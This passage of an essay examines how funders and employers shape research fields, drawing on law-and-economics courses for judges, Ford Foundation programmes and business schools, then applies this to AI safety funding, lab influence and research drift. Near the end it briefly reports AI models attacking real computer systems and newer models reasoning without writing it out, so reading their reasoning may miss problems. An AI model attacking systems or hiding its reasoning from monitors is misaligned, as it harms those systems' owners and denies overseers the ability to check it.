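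Some of the evidence suggests that judges learned a method. Their votes changed in economic cases but not clearly in others. Robert Carter, a district judge who considered the lecturers' views on race and social policy "Neanderthal", took three of the programmes anyway. His views didn't change, but he began to weigh the cost of a social benefit against the gain. According to earlier research that Ash and colleagues cite, losing parties were also less likely to appeal trained judges' antitrust rulings, which may mean the rulings were better.

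Other results suggest that the judges took an outlook from the course. Although it included statistics, trained judges used no more statistical language than before, and possibly less, so they seem to have adopted its concepts but not its tools. Judges appointed by Republicans became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. *As If the Last 30 Years Never Happened* (LPE Project, 2018), by Chen's co-authors, argues that the course brought judges into "a conservative intellectual network" as well as teaching them economics.

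Judges who learned only to compare costs with benefits should become more willing to uphold regulations whose benefits clearly exceed their costs, whereas judges who learned to distrust regulators would vote against those regulations too. The average of 16 points cannot show which lesson the judges learned, because the additional cases the agencies lost might have been ones they deserved to lose. Researchers could distinguish the two by sorting the labour and environmental cases by official estimates of costs and benefits, where these exist.

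Ash and colleagues suggest that judges trusted the course because respected economists had reputations to protect and would not misstate a result. But a lecturer can have a political effect without misstating anything, through the choice of examples. Alchian, for instance, told judges that he would not clean the air of Los Angeles even if he could do it by magic, because poor tenants in smoggy districts would then pay higher rents. Higher rents are a real cost, but a judge who hears several such examples and none about asthma gets a lopsided idea of clean air rules.

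### Funders who changed course

Conservative funders did much worse when they tried to fight in court. In the 1970s they paid for regional law firms to oppose liberal public interest lawyers. The firms became close to local businesses, which dropped their free-market principles whenever a government subsidy or restriction suited them. The firms also mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits instead of developing their own arguments. The Cato Institute's *You've Come a Long Way, Baby* gives Mountain States Legal Foundation as an example of a firm run by businessmen.

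In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a critical report on these efforts for the Scaife Foundation, a conservative donor, and it circulated widely among other donors and activists. As Muehlhauser summarises it, Horowitz wanted funders to:

- organise firms by issue instead of region, and put most of them near Washington;
- depend less on business, whose support made it hard to claim the moral high ground;
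- compete for law students, who needed to see that a conservative lawyer could be caring and intellectual;
- give up work that was easy to count but achieved little, such as filing briefs in other people's cases.

By the 1990s, several foundations had moved money from the work Horowitz had criticised to the Federalist Society and to new firms such as the Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991), which brought important cases to the Supreme Court.

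Conservative law students founded the Federalist Society in the early 1980s because they felt out of place in mostly liberal law schools. It held debates and conferences, which gave members practice in defending their ideas and introduced them to future colleagues. Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relies on, thinks people came mainly because the discussions were stimulating, as they were at Manne's courses. The contacts were a by-product, but they became very useful when Republican administrations wanted to appoint judges. A funder who wants people to make contacts may therefore do better by finding a good speaker than by setting up an event purely for networking.

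The new strategy also had more favourable conditions. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of Teles's book, connects the movement's rise to the decline of the New Deal political order and to Ronald Reagan's presidency. The later firms may have won more partly because more judges agreed with them. In *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Somin (2009) takes Teles's main finding to be that lasting legal change needs trained advocates and sympathetic judges as well as public demand. If so, the firms and the political change depended on each other.

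Horowitz's report is still a good model for a funder because it identified what was failing and led funders to move their money. Most funders find it difficult to act on such a report, because the staff who read it have usually approved the grants it criticises. Teles also found that change came mostly from new organisations, while old ones adapted late or not at all. A funder who commissions a critical review should set aside some money for organisations that don't exist yet.

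### Could a short course on AI work?

The judges study is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach officials about AI, and other evaluations found similar results. Ash and colleagues cite a finance course for American utility regulators, who afterwards set prices more in line with standard financial theory. They also cite an experiment in Brazil in which researchers told randomly chosen mayors what policy trials had found. The mayors changed their beliefs and some of their policies.

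All these officials could act on what they learned. Federal judges have life tenure, and the law often leaves them room to decide either way. A congressional aide has to persuade a member first and may leave within a few years, so the same two-week course would probably have less effect. The best audience for an AI course may be people who make decisions themselves and stay in their jobs for a long time, such as judges who hear cases about harm from AI, senior staff at regulators, and officials who decide which systems the government buys.

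A course could teach officials what current models can do, how developers test them, and which questions to ask about a test result. It is unlikely to turn officials into evaluators. Judges who attended lectures on statistics did not start writing about statistics, and checking a test for dangerous capabilities is at least as hard as that. Officials would still need specialists to advise them, though they might get better at noticing when a specialist is bluffing.

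Manne's teachers also had an advantage over AI teachers, because even Samuelson accepted the basic theory of prices and it hardly changed in twenty years. Experts on AI disagree about the size of the largest risks, and a lecture on what models can do may be out of date within months. A judge could learn the rule about fences in an hour and still not know whether a $10 million precaution against an AI accident was worth taking. If the accident could cause $100 billion in damage, and experts put its probability between one in a million and one in a thousand, the expected loss would be anywhere from $100,000 to $100 million.

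Organisers should therefore plan refresher sessions from the start. If they have too many applicants, they should admit people by lottery, which would make the effect easier to measure. They should also have sceptics teach some of the disputed topics. For example, someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe should teach part of the class on catastrophic risk. It is not enough for sceptics to explain how neural networks learn, because that would repeat what Manne did with Samuelson.

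## Keeping funders and employers from setting the conclusions

Research and evaluation are open to influence from whoever pays for them, as were Manne's courses for judges, which companies with cases in court helped to fund. A funder can choose which questions people study, an employer can reward some answers more than others, and people can keep quiet to avoid losing money or access, so funders and employers rarely need bribes or lies to shape the conclusions.

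| Route to capture | Example in AI safety | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The funder chooses the questions | A donor pays for tests of dangerous capabilities but not for work on whether companies should stop building | Researchers propose different topics once they know the donor's priorities, or name other priorities in an anonymous survey |
| The employer rewards some answers | A lab promotes people whose tests clear its models for release | Teams with different employers reach different answers about the same model |
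| People censor themselves | An evaluator drops a criticism to keep access to a company's models | People say things anonymously, or after leaving, that they did not say before |

Researchers could follow the same people over time, as Ash and colleagues did with judges, to see whether their published views change after they join a lab or accept its money. Comparing the views of lab employees and outsiders isn't enough, because labs may hire people who already approve of them. Even the better test would have difficulty detecting self-censorship, because unwritten papers leave no record.

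### Ford money and area studies

After the Second World War, the American government wanted people who knew the languages and politics of the Soviet Union, China and the newly independent countries, but universities had few of them. Foundations helped train them through area studies, which combined the language, history and social science of one region. The historian Bruce Cumings reports in *Boundary Displacement* (1997) that the Ford Foundation gave 34 universities $270 million for area studies between 1953 and 1966, roughly $3 billion in today's money. By the early 1970s, Ford's fellowships had also supported about 2,000 doctoral students, many of whom did research abroad.

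The field had close links with the government from the start. Several of its founders had worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 provided federal money for university language and area centres. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, welcomed the "high measure of interpenetration" between area programmes and the intelligence agencies. He became president of the Ford Foundation two years later.

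Cumings argued that foundations and intelligence agencies together shaped which regions and questions scholars took seriously. In *Know Your Enemy* (2009), David Engerman gave a more mixed account of specialists on the Soviet Union. Their sponsors also paid for work on Russian literature and history, and the specialists often disagreed with each other and with the government.

Both accounts can be right, because a funder can pay for research on Indonesia without deciding what the researchers conclude. Ford supported George Kahin's project on modern Indonesia at Cornell, but this did not secure his support for American policy, and he became one of the best-known academic critics of the Vietnam War.

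The evidence that scholars stayed silent is better. In 1968 younger specialists founded the Committee of Concerned Asian Scholars, whose statement of purpose condemned the "complicity or silence" of their profession over Vietnam. But the Ford Foundation may not have caused that silence. Senior scholars of Asia remembered the early 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy accused the China specialist Owen Lattimore of being a Soviet spy, and some scholars presumably supported the war. A funder who wants to know why a field's members say little about a subject would have to ask them in confidence.

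### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the Garland Fund changed the main goal of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which had made its name by fighting lynching. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed an anti-lynching bill that the NAACP supported, but Southern senators blocked it. Charles Garland, a young heir who disapproved of inherited wealth, set up the fund that same year to support radical causes.

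Francis used the two organisations' records to argue that the fund's directors, who were mainly interested in workers and education, drew the NAACP away from protecting Black people against mob violence. Francis calls this "movement capture". In 1930 the fund approved $100,000 for a legal campaign with segregated schools as a central target, but paid only a fraction of it after the stock market crash. The campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against school segregation.

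One reply is that influence ran both ways, because James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP's staff in the 1920s, also sat on the fund's board. The NAACP kept lobbying for anti-lynching laws through the 1930s, and the House passed another bill in 1937. The NAACP's leaders also had their own reasons to try the courts, because the Senate had shown it could block legislation and recorded lynchings had fallen since the start of the 1920s.

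These facts make it unlikely that the fund dictated the change, but it could still have tipped a close decision. The victory in *Brown* doesn't show whether it did, because an organisation can succeed at a goal it would not have chosen itself. The best evidence would be what the NAACP's leaders wanted to do before they knew what the fund would support. Organisations today could write down their plans before they talk to a funder, and later compare them with the work they did.

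### Ideas that suit wealthy backers

Money can also change which ideas spread without changing anybody's plans. Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, grew from a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 into the leading economic outlook in the United States and Britain by about 1980. Its supporters patiently cultivated academics, journalists and think tanks. But Muehlhauser suspects that the biggest reason it succeeded was that policies such as deregulation and privatisation tended to benefit large companies and their owners, who could afford to promote them. He therefore doubts that the same strategy would work as well for ideas without such backers. The environmental and animal advocacy movements had to rely much more on small donors.

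This could happen without any economist changing their mind, as long as those who already favoured free markets got more chairs, staff and publicity. AI safety could develop in the same way. The view that careful companies should build advanced AI and study its dangers suits the owners of those companies, unlike the view that nobody should build it yet. If the owners become major donors, the first view will probably spread faster, whether or not it has better arguments. It could still be right, but its popularity would be weak evidence for it.

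### A close-knit field

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. They examined four parts of its culture: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might discover AI safety through a campus group, read the community's books and forums, follow its career advice into a job, and then write for the same forums. Members also move into companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas now reach people who have never heard of it.

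Shared funding is part of this account. The FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, funded many of the community's organisations and projects in 2022. It closed when FTX went bankrupt later that year. The community kept going, so no single donor's money can explain its persistence, though other donors were still funding it.

The study describes a mechanism but doesn't show that it led to false conclusions. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so we can't tell from their study whether AI safety is more closed than other fields. Molecular biologists also train their own students, referee each other's papers and recommend each other for jobs.

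*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorting them by keyword into AI safety, AI ethics (which deals mainly with present harms such as bias) or a mixture. It found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. Among collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher; the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. On this measure AI safety is insular, but only slightly more so than AI ethics, the field that criticises it most. The data leave out forum posts and preprints, where much safety work first appears, so they could understate the difference.

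Disagreement within the field also counts against the charge of groupthink. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 expert interviews from 2023 and early 2024, found more division than outsiders might expect. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", but they also describe disagreement over whether OpenAI and Anthropic help or harm, and whether companies should pause. But people who disagree fiercely about strategy can still share unchecked assumptions, such as how soon very powerful AI will arrive.

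A close network also saves time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to consider someone already known than to vet a stranger. But the network includes people who are supposed to check each other's work. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts of interest in good faith. The article is modest evidence against self-censorship, since it names Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, as part of the problem.

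### Who pays for AI safety in 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the fullest recent list of funders. Manifund is a small funder itself, and many of its figures are best guesses from public information:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
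| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

Coefficient Giving therefore provided about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and is expected to provide about 54% in 2026. These shares are rough because the 2026 figures are forecasts, some include work on other subjects, and money passed from one funder to another can be counted twice. The $409 million also covers more than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and field-building.

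Economists often summarise concentration with this formula:

*Equivalent number of equal funders = 1 ÷ sum of the squares of each funder's share*

For four equal funders, each with a share of 0.25, the formula gives 4. For the listed funders, it gives just under two in 2025 and about three in 2026. Funding is becoming less concentrated, but the field is still much closer to having three equal funders than thirteen.

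Funding looks more concentrated when counted by donor instead of by organisation. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of Coefficient Giving's money with Cari Tuna, is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He also planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down can still get a fresh assessment from SFF's evaluators. But if Moskovitz stopped giving, both funders would have less money at the same time, and SFF would have to rely on its original donor, Jaan Tallinn, who is paying for the other $34 million of that round.

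Some grantees already plan around their main funder. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" His *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that the best test of concentration is whether another funder could take over if the main one withdrew, and that for many grantees none could. Lewars admits a conflict of interest, because new donors are his potential clients. The question he heard is also ambiguous, since an organisation might ask it because it plans to abandon a good idea or merely because it wants to explain the idea well.

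The influence of funders and employers on research topics is similarly hard to establish. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers may also have chosen it because they found it promising. If funders were the cause, interest in the topic should have grown much more slowly among researchers without access to their money.

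### Money from the frontier labs

The largest new donors own stakes in the companies the field is supposed to examine. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, then worth around $130 billion. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the foundation's programme on AI risks. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants from this programme. By November it had not published a list of the grants or set up a way to apply for AI safety funding, according to Manifund.

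Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Sataua (2026) put the pledge's October value at nearly $80 billion in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The company has also put about 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund.

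Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety along with causes such as global health. If the founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety each year, that would be $1.1 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

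Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable" and that the founders have yet to decide who will receive the money. This may threaten charities' independence more than a completed gift would, because a charity that hopes for money has more reason to avoid criticising the donor than one that already has it. Hundreds of organisations could face that pressure for years without any founder having asked for anything.

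The pledges also lose value when Anthropic does. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce them by about $11 billion, six times what all the listed funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. An evaluator whose report delayed an important model might therefore lower the share price and reduce the money available to its own field. Few evaluators would consciously hide a danger for that reason, but it's a poor incentive to build into their funding.

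Labs also influence people as employers. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Shares in the lab add to the attraction. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people in the AI world encourage each other to believe that anyone without a stake in a frontier lab will have no economic leverage in future. Someone who believes this will find it hard to take a job as a government inspector at any salary a government could realistically offer.

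The influence can begin during training. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects in its fellowship, and more than a third of past fellows have joined the company. Fellows who hope for a job there know that their potential employer will judge their work. Few fellows in general programmes seem to end up in the labs' other work; the rough estimate for late-stage fellowships was 4.5%. But that figure only measures where people went, and a fellow who goes to a university might still avoid offending a possible future employer.

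### Changing labs from inside

People who join labs to work on safety have a good argument for doing so, because labs decide how to train a model and when to release it, and a researcher on staff can raise a problem while there is still time to fix it. Outside evaluators often see less, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had considered most informative. But working at a lab doesn't guarantee good access. Some lab employees told Transformer that they had little more access to models than academics do.

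Others fear the field will come to depend on companies it should be judging. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, not whether it was right. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," the former employee said. A former researcher at OpenAI also thought claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

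If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI rewarded some answers and its researchers censored themselves. But the accounts are anonymous recollections of one company. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he expected this to be harder now. A lab could help settle the matter by letting an outsider compare the papers its safety staff submitted for review with those it allowed them to publish.

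Funders have had the same argument about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Campos and Schiff report that critics blamed the grant for speeding up AI. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. The first defence weakens the second, because OpenAI had less reason to listen to the donor if it could easily replace the money.

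The case for working inside a lab is strongest when the job is to find a better way to train or test a model, because the employer and the researcher both want the method to work. An employer may lose money if a researcher decides that a model isn't safe enough to release, so the case is weakest for that job. Funders could therefore leave much of the work on methods to the labs, which can afford it, and concentrate on people outside the labs who can judge whether models are safe enough to release.

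### Safeguards and what they cost

A project can more easily survive one funder's disapproval when the field has several funders. Suppose each funder has a 50% chance of rejecting a good but unwelcome project, such as a critical study of the field itself. Half of such projects go unfunded if there is one funder, but only 3% do if there are five who decide independently. But harmful projects also get more chances. If each funder has a 5% chance of backing a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one does so rises from 5% with one funder to 23% with five and 54% with fifteen.

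Lewars accepts this danger but thinks a handful of professional funders could control it by consulting each other. This works only up to a point, because funders who always follow each other's advice effectively act as one funder. They could share facts about a project's risks and still decide separately. New funders may also hire staff away from old ones, in which case the same few people would make the decisions at different organizations.

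A funder can refuse money that creates a conflict of interest. Astralis takes none from major AI companies or their employees, and still expects to raise about $100 million in 2026 from more than a dozen donors. It will have to turn down more potential donations from the spring, when many Anthropic employees can first sell or give away most of their shares. Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity companies, but normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy grants might affect. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Any profit does some good, but doesn't fund AI safety. Giving away the shares also doesn't remove conflicts that come from friendships between grantmakers and people at the labs.

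Under independent selection, someone other than the donor chooses the grantees. Horizon already selects its fellows this way, though critics still object to its dependence on one main source of money. SFF asks part-time evaluators for recommendations, and used twelve in 2026. Its chief executive admitted that the year's process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund did not go ahead. In October 2026 SFF also withdrew a recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A funder may have good reasons to do that, but other grantees will notice, so it should say in advance what kinds of statement would lose someone a grant.

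Companies can pay into a pool that somebody else controls, so that researchers with grants from it have less reason to please any one company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of a research fund of more than £27 million at Britain's AI Security Institute. The fund hasn't published how much each backer gave, so outsiders can't tell how much money it would lose if one of them left.

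Publishing the terms of a grant is comparatively easy. The most useful terms to publish are who chose the question, who can see a draft, who can delay or block publication, and whether the grant depends on continued access to a company's models. METR's right to disclose that redactions had occurred is a good example. Companies may respond to stricter terms by sharing less. An evaluator then has to choose between secret evidence that readers must take on trust and weaker evidence that anyone can check.

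An endowment protects an organisation from future donors, but it needs a lot of money. If METR had put its $71 million of commitments into an endowment and spent 4% a year, it would have had $2.8 million annually. At a guessed $500,000 a year per evaluator, that pays for five or six people indefinitely, instead of 47 for three years. The endowment is the worse choice if the next three years matter most. Paying a five-year grant in full at the start gives much of the same protection for less money. Under either arrangement, an evaluation organisation that receives shares in a lab should sell them at once.

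Limits on changing jobs can keep the hope of future employment from influencing an evaluator's conclusions. For a year after leaving, a senior American bank examiner can't take a job with a bank they recently examined. A similar rule for AI evaluators would be harsher, because there are so few frontier labs that one person might examine all of them, and some good candidates would refuse the job. A funder could pay departing evaluators to spend the year training their successors, which would also help with the shortage of supervisors. People moving from a lab to an evaluation organization could sell their shares in the lab and stay off reviews of it for a year, though a team of six can't spare many people.

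These rules are meant to keep people honest, but funders can also pay someone to check the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers assessed by one person is a tiny sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check reaches only 28%. If repeating a study costs a fifth as much as the original, a funder could check about half of the studies it pays for with a tenth of its budget. It would have to secure access to the models in advance, because a lab has little reason to grant access after an unwelcome result.

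## Telling drift from justified change

A field can drift from its founders' question even if no funder or employer wants it to. Such drift is hard to recognise because researchers also have good reasons to change direction when they learn something, as chemists did when they stopped trying to turn lead into gold.

### How a field moves without deciding to

Hiring committees rarely have time to read everything a candidate has written, so they count papers, citations and prizes. Journal editors prefer results that referees can check. Both habits are sensible, but they favour questions that produce measurable results quickly.

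Suppose half the researchers in a field work on a hard question and publish two papers a year each, while the other half work on an easier one and publish three. If each group gets jobs in proportion to its papers, the hard question's share of researchers will fall to 40% in the next generation, 31% in the one after and 12% in the fifth, even if everyone in the field still thinks it matters more.

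Training makes the change difficult to reverse. Professors teach the methods they know, and their students later referee papers and sit on hiring committees. Funders reinforce the change, because a grant officer can defend a renewal more easily with a list of publications than with a report that a hard problem remains unsolved. Outsiders may not notice the change if the field keeps its name, as nanotechnology did.

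Some AI researchers describe such pressures. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why the field so rarely collects evidence from people. Most agreed such evidence was valuable. They mainly blamed a lack of time, money and access to participants, but many also reported tensions with their mentors and institutions. "People have this obsession with a single metric," one interviewee said. Those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested than most in research on people, so they may overstate the obstacles.

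Bo and colleagues also give explainable AI as an example of what can go wrong. Researchers built tools on the assumption that people would make better decisions if a model's outputs came with explanations. Others tested this on people and found that explanations could make users rely on the model too much and decide worse. The tools could improve by the field's technical measures without helping anyone.

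### Ford and the business schools

In the early 1950s, most American business schools taught the daily running of a company and paid little attention to economics or statistics. Even Harvard struggled to attract the best students. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Bolsters Business Education*, the Ford Foundation set out to put business education on a firmer academic footing, fit it to the needs of the American economy and make it more efficient.

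Ford had spent $46.3 million by 1965, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Birth of the Modern MBA*. About half went to the schools, and the rest paid for fellowships, research, workshops and publications. Philanthropy Roundtable puts the total at $35 million over 12 years, perhaps because it counts fewer programmes. Even the higher figure is about a sixth of what Ford gave universities for area studies in roughly the same period.

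Much of the money went into training and hiring researchers. Harvard received $2 million in 1954 to train more teachers, do more research and create two research professorships (Linden, 1954, *Ford Fund Gives $2 Million To Business School Project*). *Time* reported another $1.1 million for Harvard's doctoral programme and $1.375 million for the University of Chicago's business school, which was then little known. Chicago put $1 million into two endowed professorships and the rest into fellowships and grants for its faculty.

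In 1959 the Ford Foundation published *Higher Education for Business*, by the economists Robert Gordon and James Howell, and sent it to every full-time business school teacher. The report urged schools to admit better students and to draw more on economics, statistics and the social sciences. Other business schools copied the elite programmes, much as law schools later copied each other's centres for law and economics. Business schools increasingly hired people with research doctorates, many of whom had never worked in management.

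The report divided people from the start. *Did They Or Didn't They* (1963), an article in a journal for company trainers, called it famous or "infamous", depending on the reader. By 2005 the complaint was that business schools had lost touch with management. Warren Bennis and James O'Toole, who both taught at a business school, argued in Harvard Business Review that schools judged themselves by the rigour of their research rather than by how well their graduates could manage.

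Other critics focus on what the new professors taught. Fourcade and Khurana argue that business schools helped spread Chicago-style economics and a narrowly financial view of the company. A review of Khurana's history of business schools, *From Higher Aims to Hired Hands*, adds that the schools came to depend on steady foundation grants and so accepted the conditions attached.

Defenders can reply that scholarship improved a great deal. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors that has reason to favour stories of successful giving, credits Ford with higher admission standards and more rigorous courses. Another piece of evidence is that Merton Miller, of Chicago's business school, shared a Nobel Prize in 1990 for work on how companies finance themselves. But critics can cite the same kind of research as an example of a narrowly financial view of the company.

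Both sides could be right, since Ford had several aims. It meant to make business schools more academic, so that change wasn't drift. But it also wanted business education to serve the economy, and nobody had a good measure of whether graduates were becoming better managers. Schools could easily count doctorates and publications, and they kept hiring on that basis after Ford's funding ended. Practical teaching could therefore have suffered without anyone choosing to neglect it.

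It is hard to know whether a different approach would have worked better, partly because the foundations exported the American model, leaving fewer schools to compare it with. US foundations helped set up business schools in Europe from the early 1950s, according to HistPhil (2021), a blog on the history of philanthropy. Cooke and Kumar (2019) describe the foundations as having a "determining influence" over management education in three parts of the world.

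### What AI safety researchers publish

AI safety has changed direction much faster. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, collected 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 as AI safety research. The main topics changed as follows. Paper counts are calculated from the percentages, so the 2025 counts are approximate.

| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Papers | Share of safety papers, 2025 | Papers |
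|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | 417 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | 8 |
| Defence, robustness and related work | 18% | 6 | 60% | 770 |

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an idealised agent reasons and makes decisions. Levine's problem about programs that read each other's code is an example. The last row includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, training them to behave well and adding safeguards.

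Agent foundations collapsed as a share of safety research, but it had about as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Safety research as a whole grew from 34 papers to 1,282 over that period. So the field kept working on the subject, but hardly any of the new researchers took it up, at least in the work they presented at these conferences. The 2020 percentages are also unstable, since two more papers on agent foundations would have raised its share by about five points.

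The trend also depends on how Silva and Oduro classified the papers. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into AI safety, AI ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and kept uncertain cases as safety or ethics. In a second stage, another version of the model assessed how central safety was to each of the kept papers, removed those that mentioned it only in passing, and gave the rest a main topic. A model from a different company chose the same topic group 85% of the time.

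The definitions favoured interpretability in the early years. Silva and Oduro counted general insights into how models work as safety research, even when the model was a toy, but counted work on making models resist attack only if it concerned language models or AI agents. A 2020 paper on protecting an image classifier from attack therefore went under reliability, while a 2025 paper on protecting a chatbot counted as safety. This rule must explain some of the rise from 18% to 60%, but probably not most of it, because companies had meanwhile released chatbots to the public and people had started attacking them.

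Which papers count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. Silva and Oduro classified as safety only 27% of the papers in this collection that Roytburg and Miller had labelled that way.

The sample also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Only 11 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about tests for dangerous capabilities, although the specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated such tests among the most promising areas of research. METR and the frontier labs publish many of their tests as reports, so this gap is less alarming than it would be if conference papers were the whole field.

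Not every gap is a sign of drift. Silva and Oduro mainly examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found no safety paper that named Black communities in its abstract. Only about 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, and that share barely changed over the six years. A critic can fairly call this view of safety narrow, but it was already narrow in 2020, so the field didn't drift into it.

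Fellowship projects can show a change of direction earlier than conference papers, since mentors choose the projects before fellows have anything to publish. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentors' research streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly by December 2026, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg sees each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. One year's count can't show a trend, but funders could repeat the count every year at little cost. They should weight each project by the number of fellows it takes, because a project with ten fellows affects the field more than a project with one.

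### Four tests

Counts of papers and projects can show that a field has moved but not whether it should have. Four questions help with that:

- Did anyone give a reason? People can argue with a reason, whereas drift usually happens without an announcement. But a large field has nobody to speak for it, so silence is only a warning sign. A fluent explanation can also come long after the real cause.
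- Did the evidence come before the move? Gordon and Howell had good evidence that business schools were weak before they recommended more research. They had much less evidence that research would produce better managers.
- Does anyone still fund the abandoned question? The evidence against it could be wrong, or new tools could make it easier. A few people need to be working on it to find out.
- Would anyone notice if the founders' problem got worse? Business schools knew how much their professors published, but could easily have missed a decline in how well their graduates managed.

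The last question matters most because a field can have good reasons for changing its methods and still stop checking the danger it was created to deal with.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had changed direction. For years the team had mainly tried to understand models completely, by breaking them into recognisable parts and working out how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at less detailed levels.

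Anthropic gave reasons for the change. Lindsey wrote that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so people who read a model's written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A complete account of how a model works has also proved difficult to produce. These are good reasons, though they also suit a company that has to explain its models' misbehaviour in public.

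Lindsey described a shift that took place over the past year, but Anthropic disclosed the attacks in the summer of 2026 and did not release Mythos 5.2 until that November. These events could explain why the team continued the shift, but not why the shift began.

Better evidence came from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that the team had given up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and would judge its methods by how well they performed on practical tasks.

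The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. For the first six months, it tried to improve a score for how well the autoencoders reconstructed that activity, and Nanda admitted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to learning little from this. When the team then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, they were good for coming up with unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

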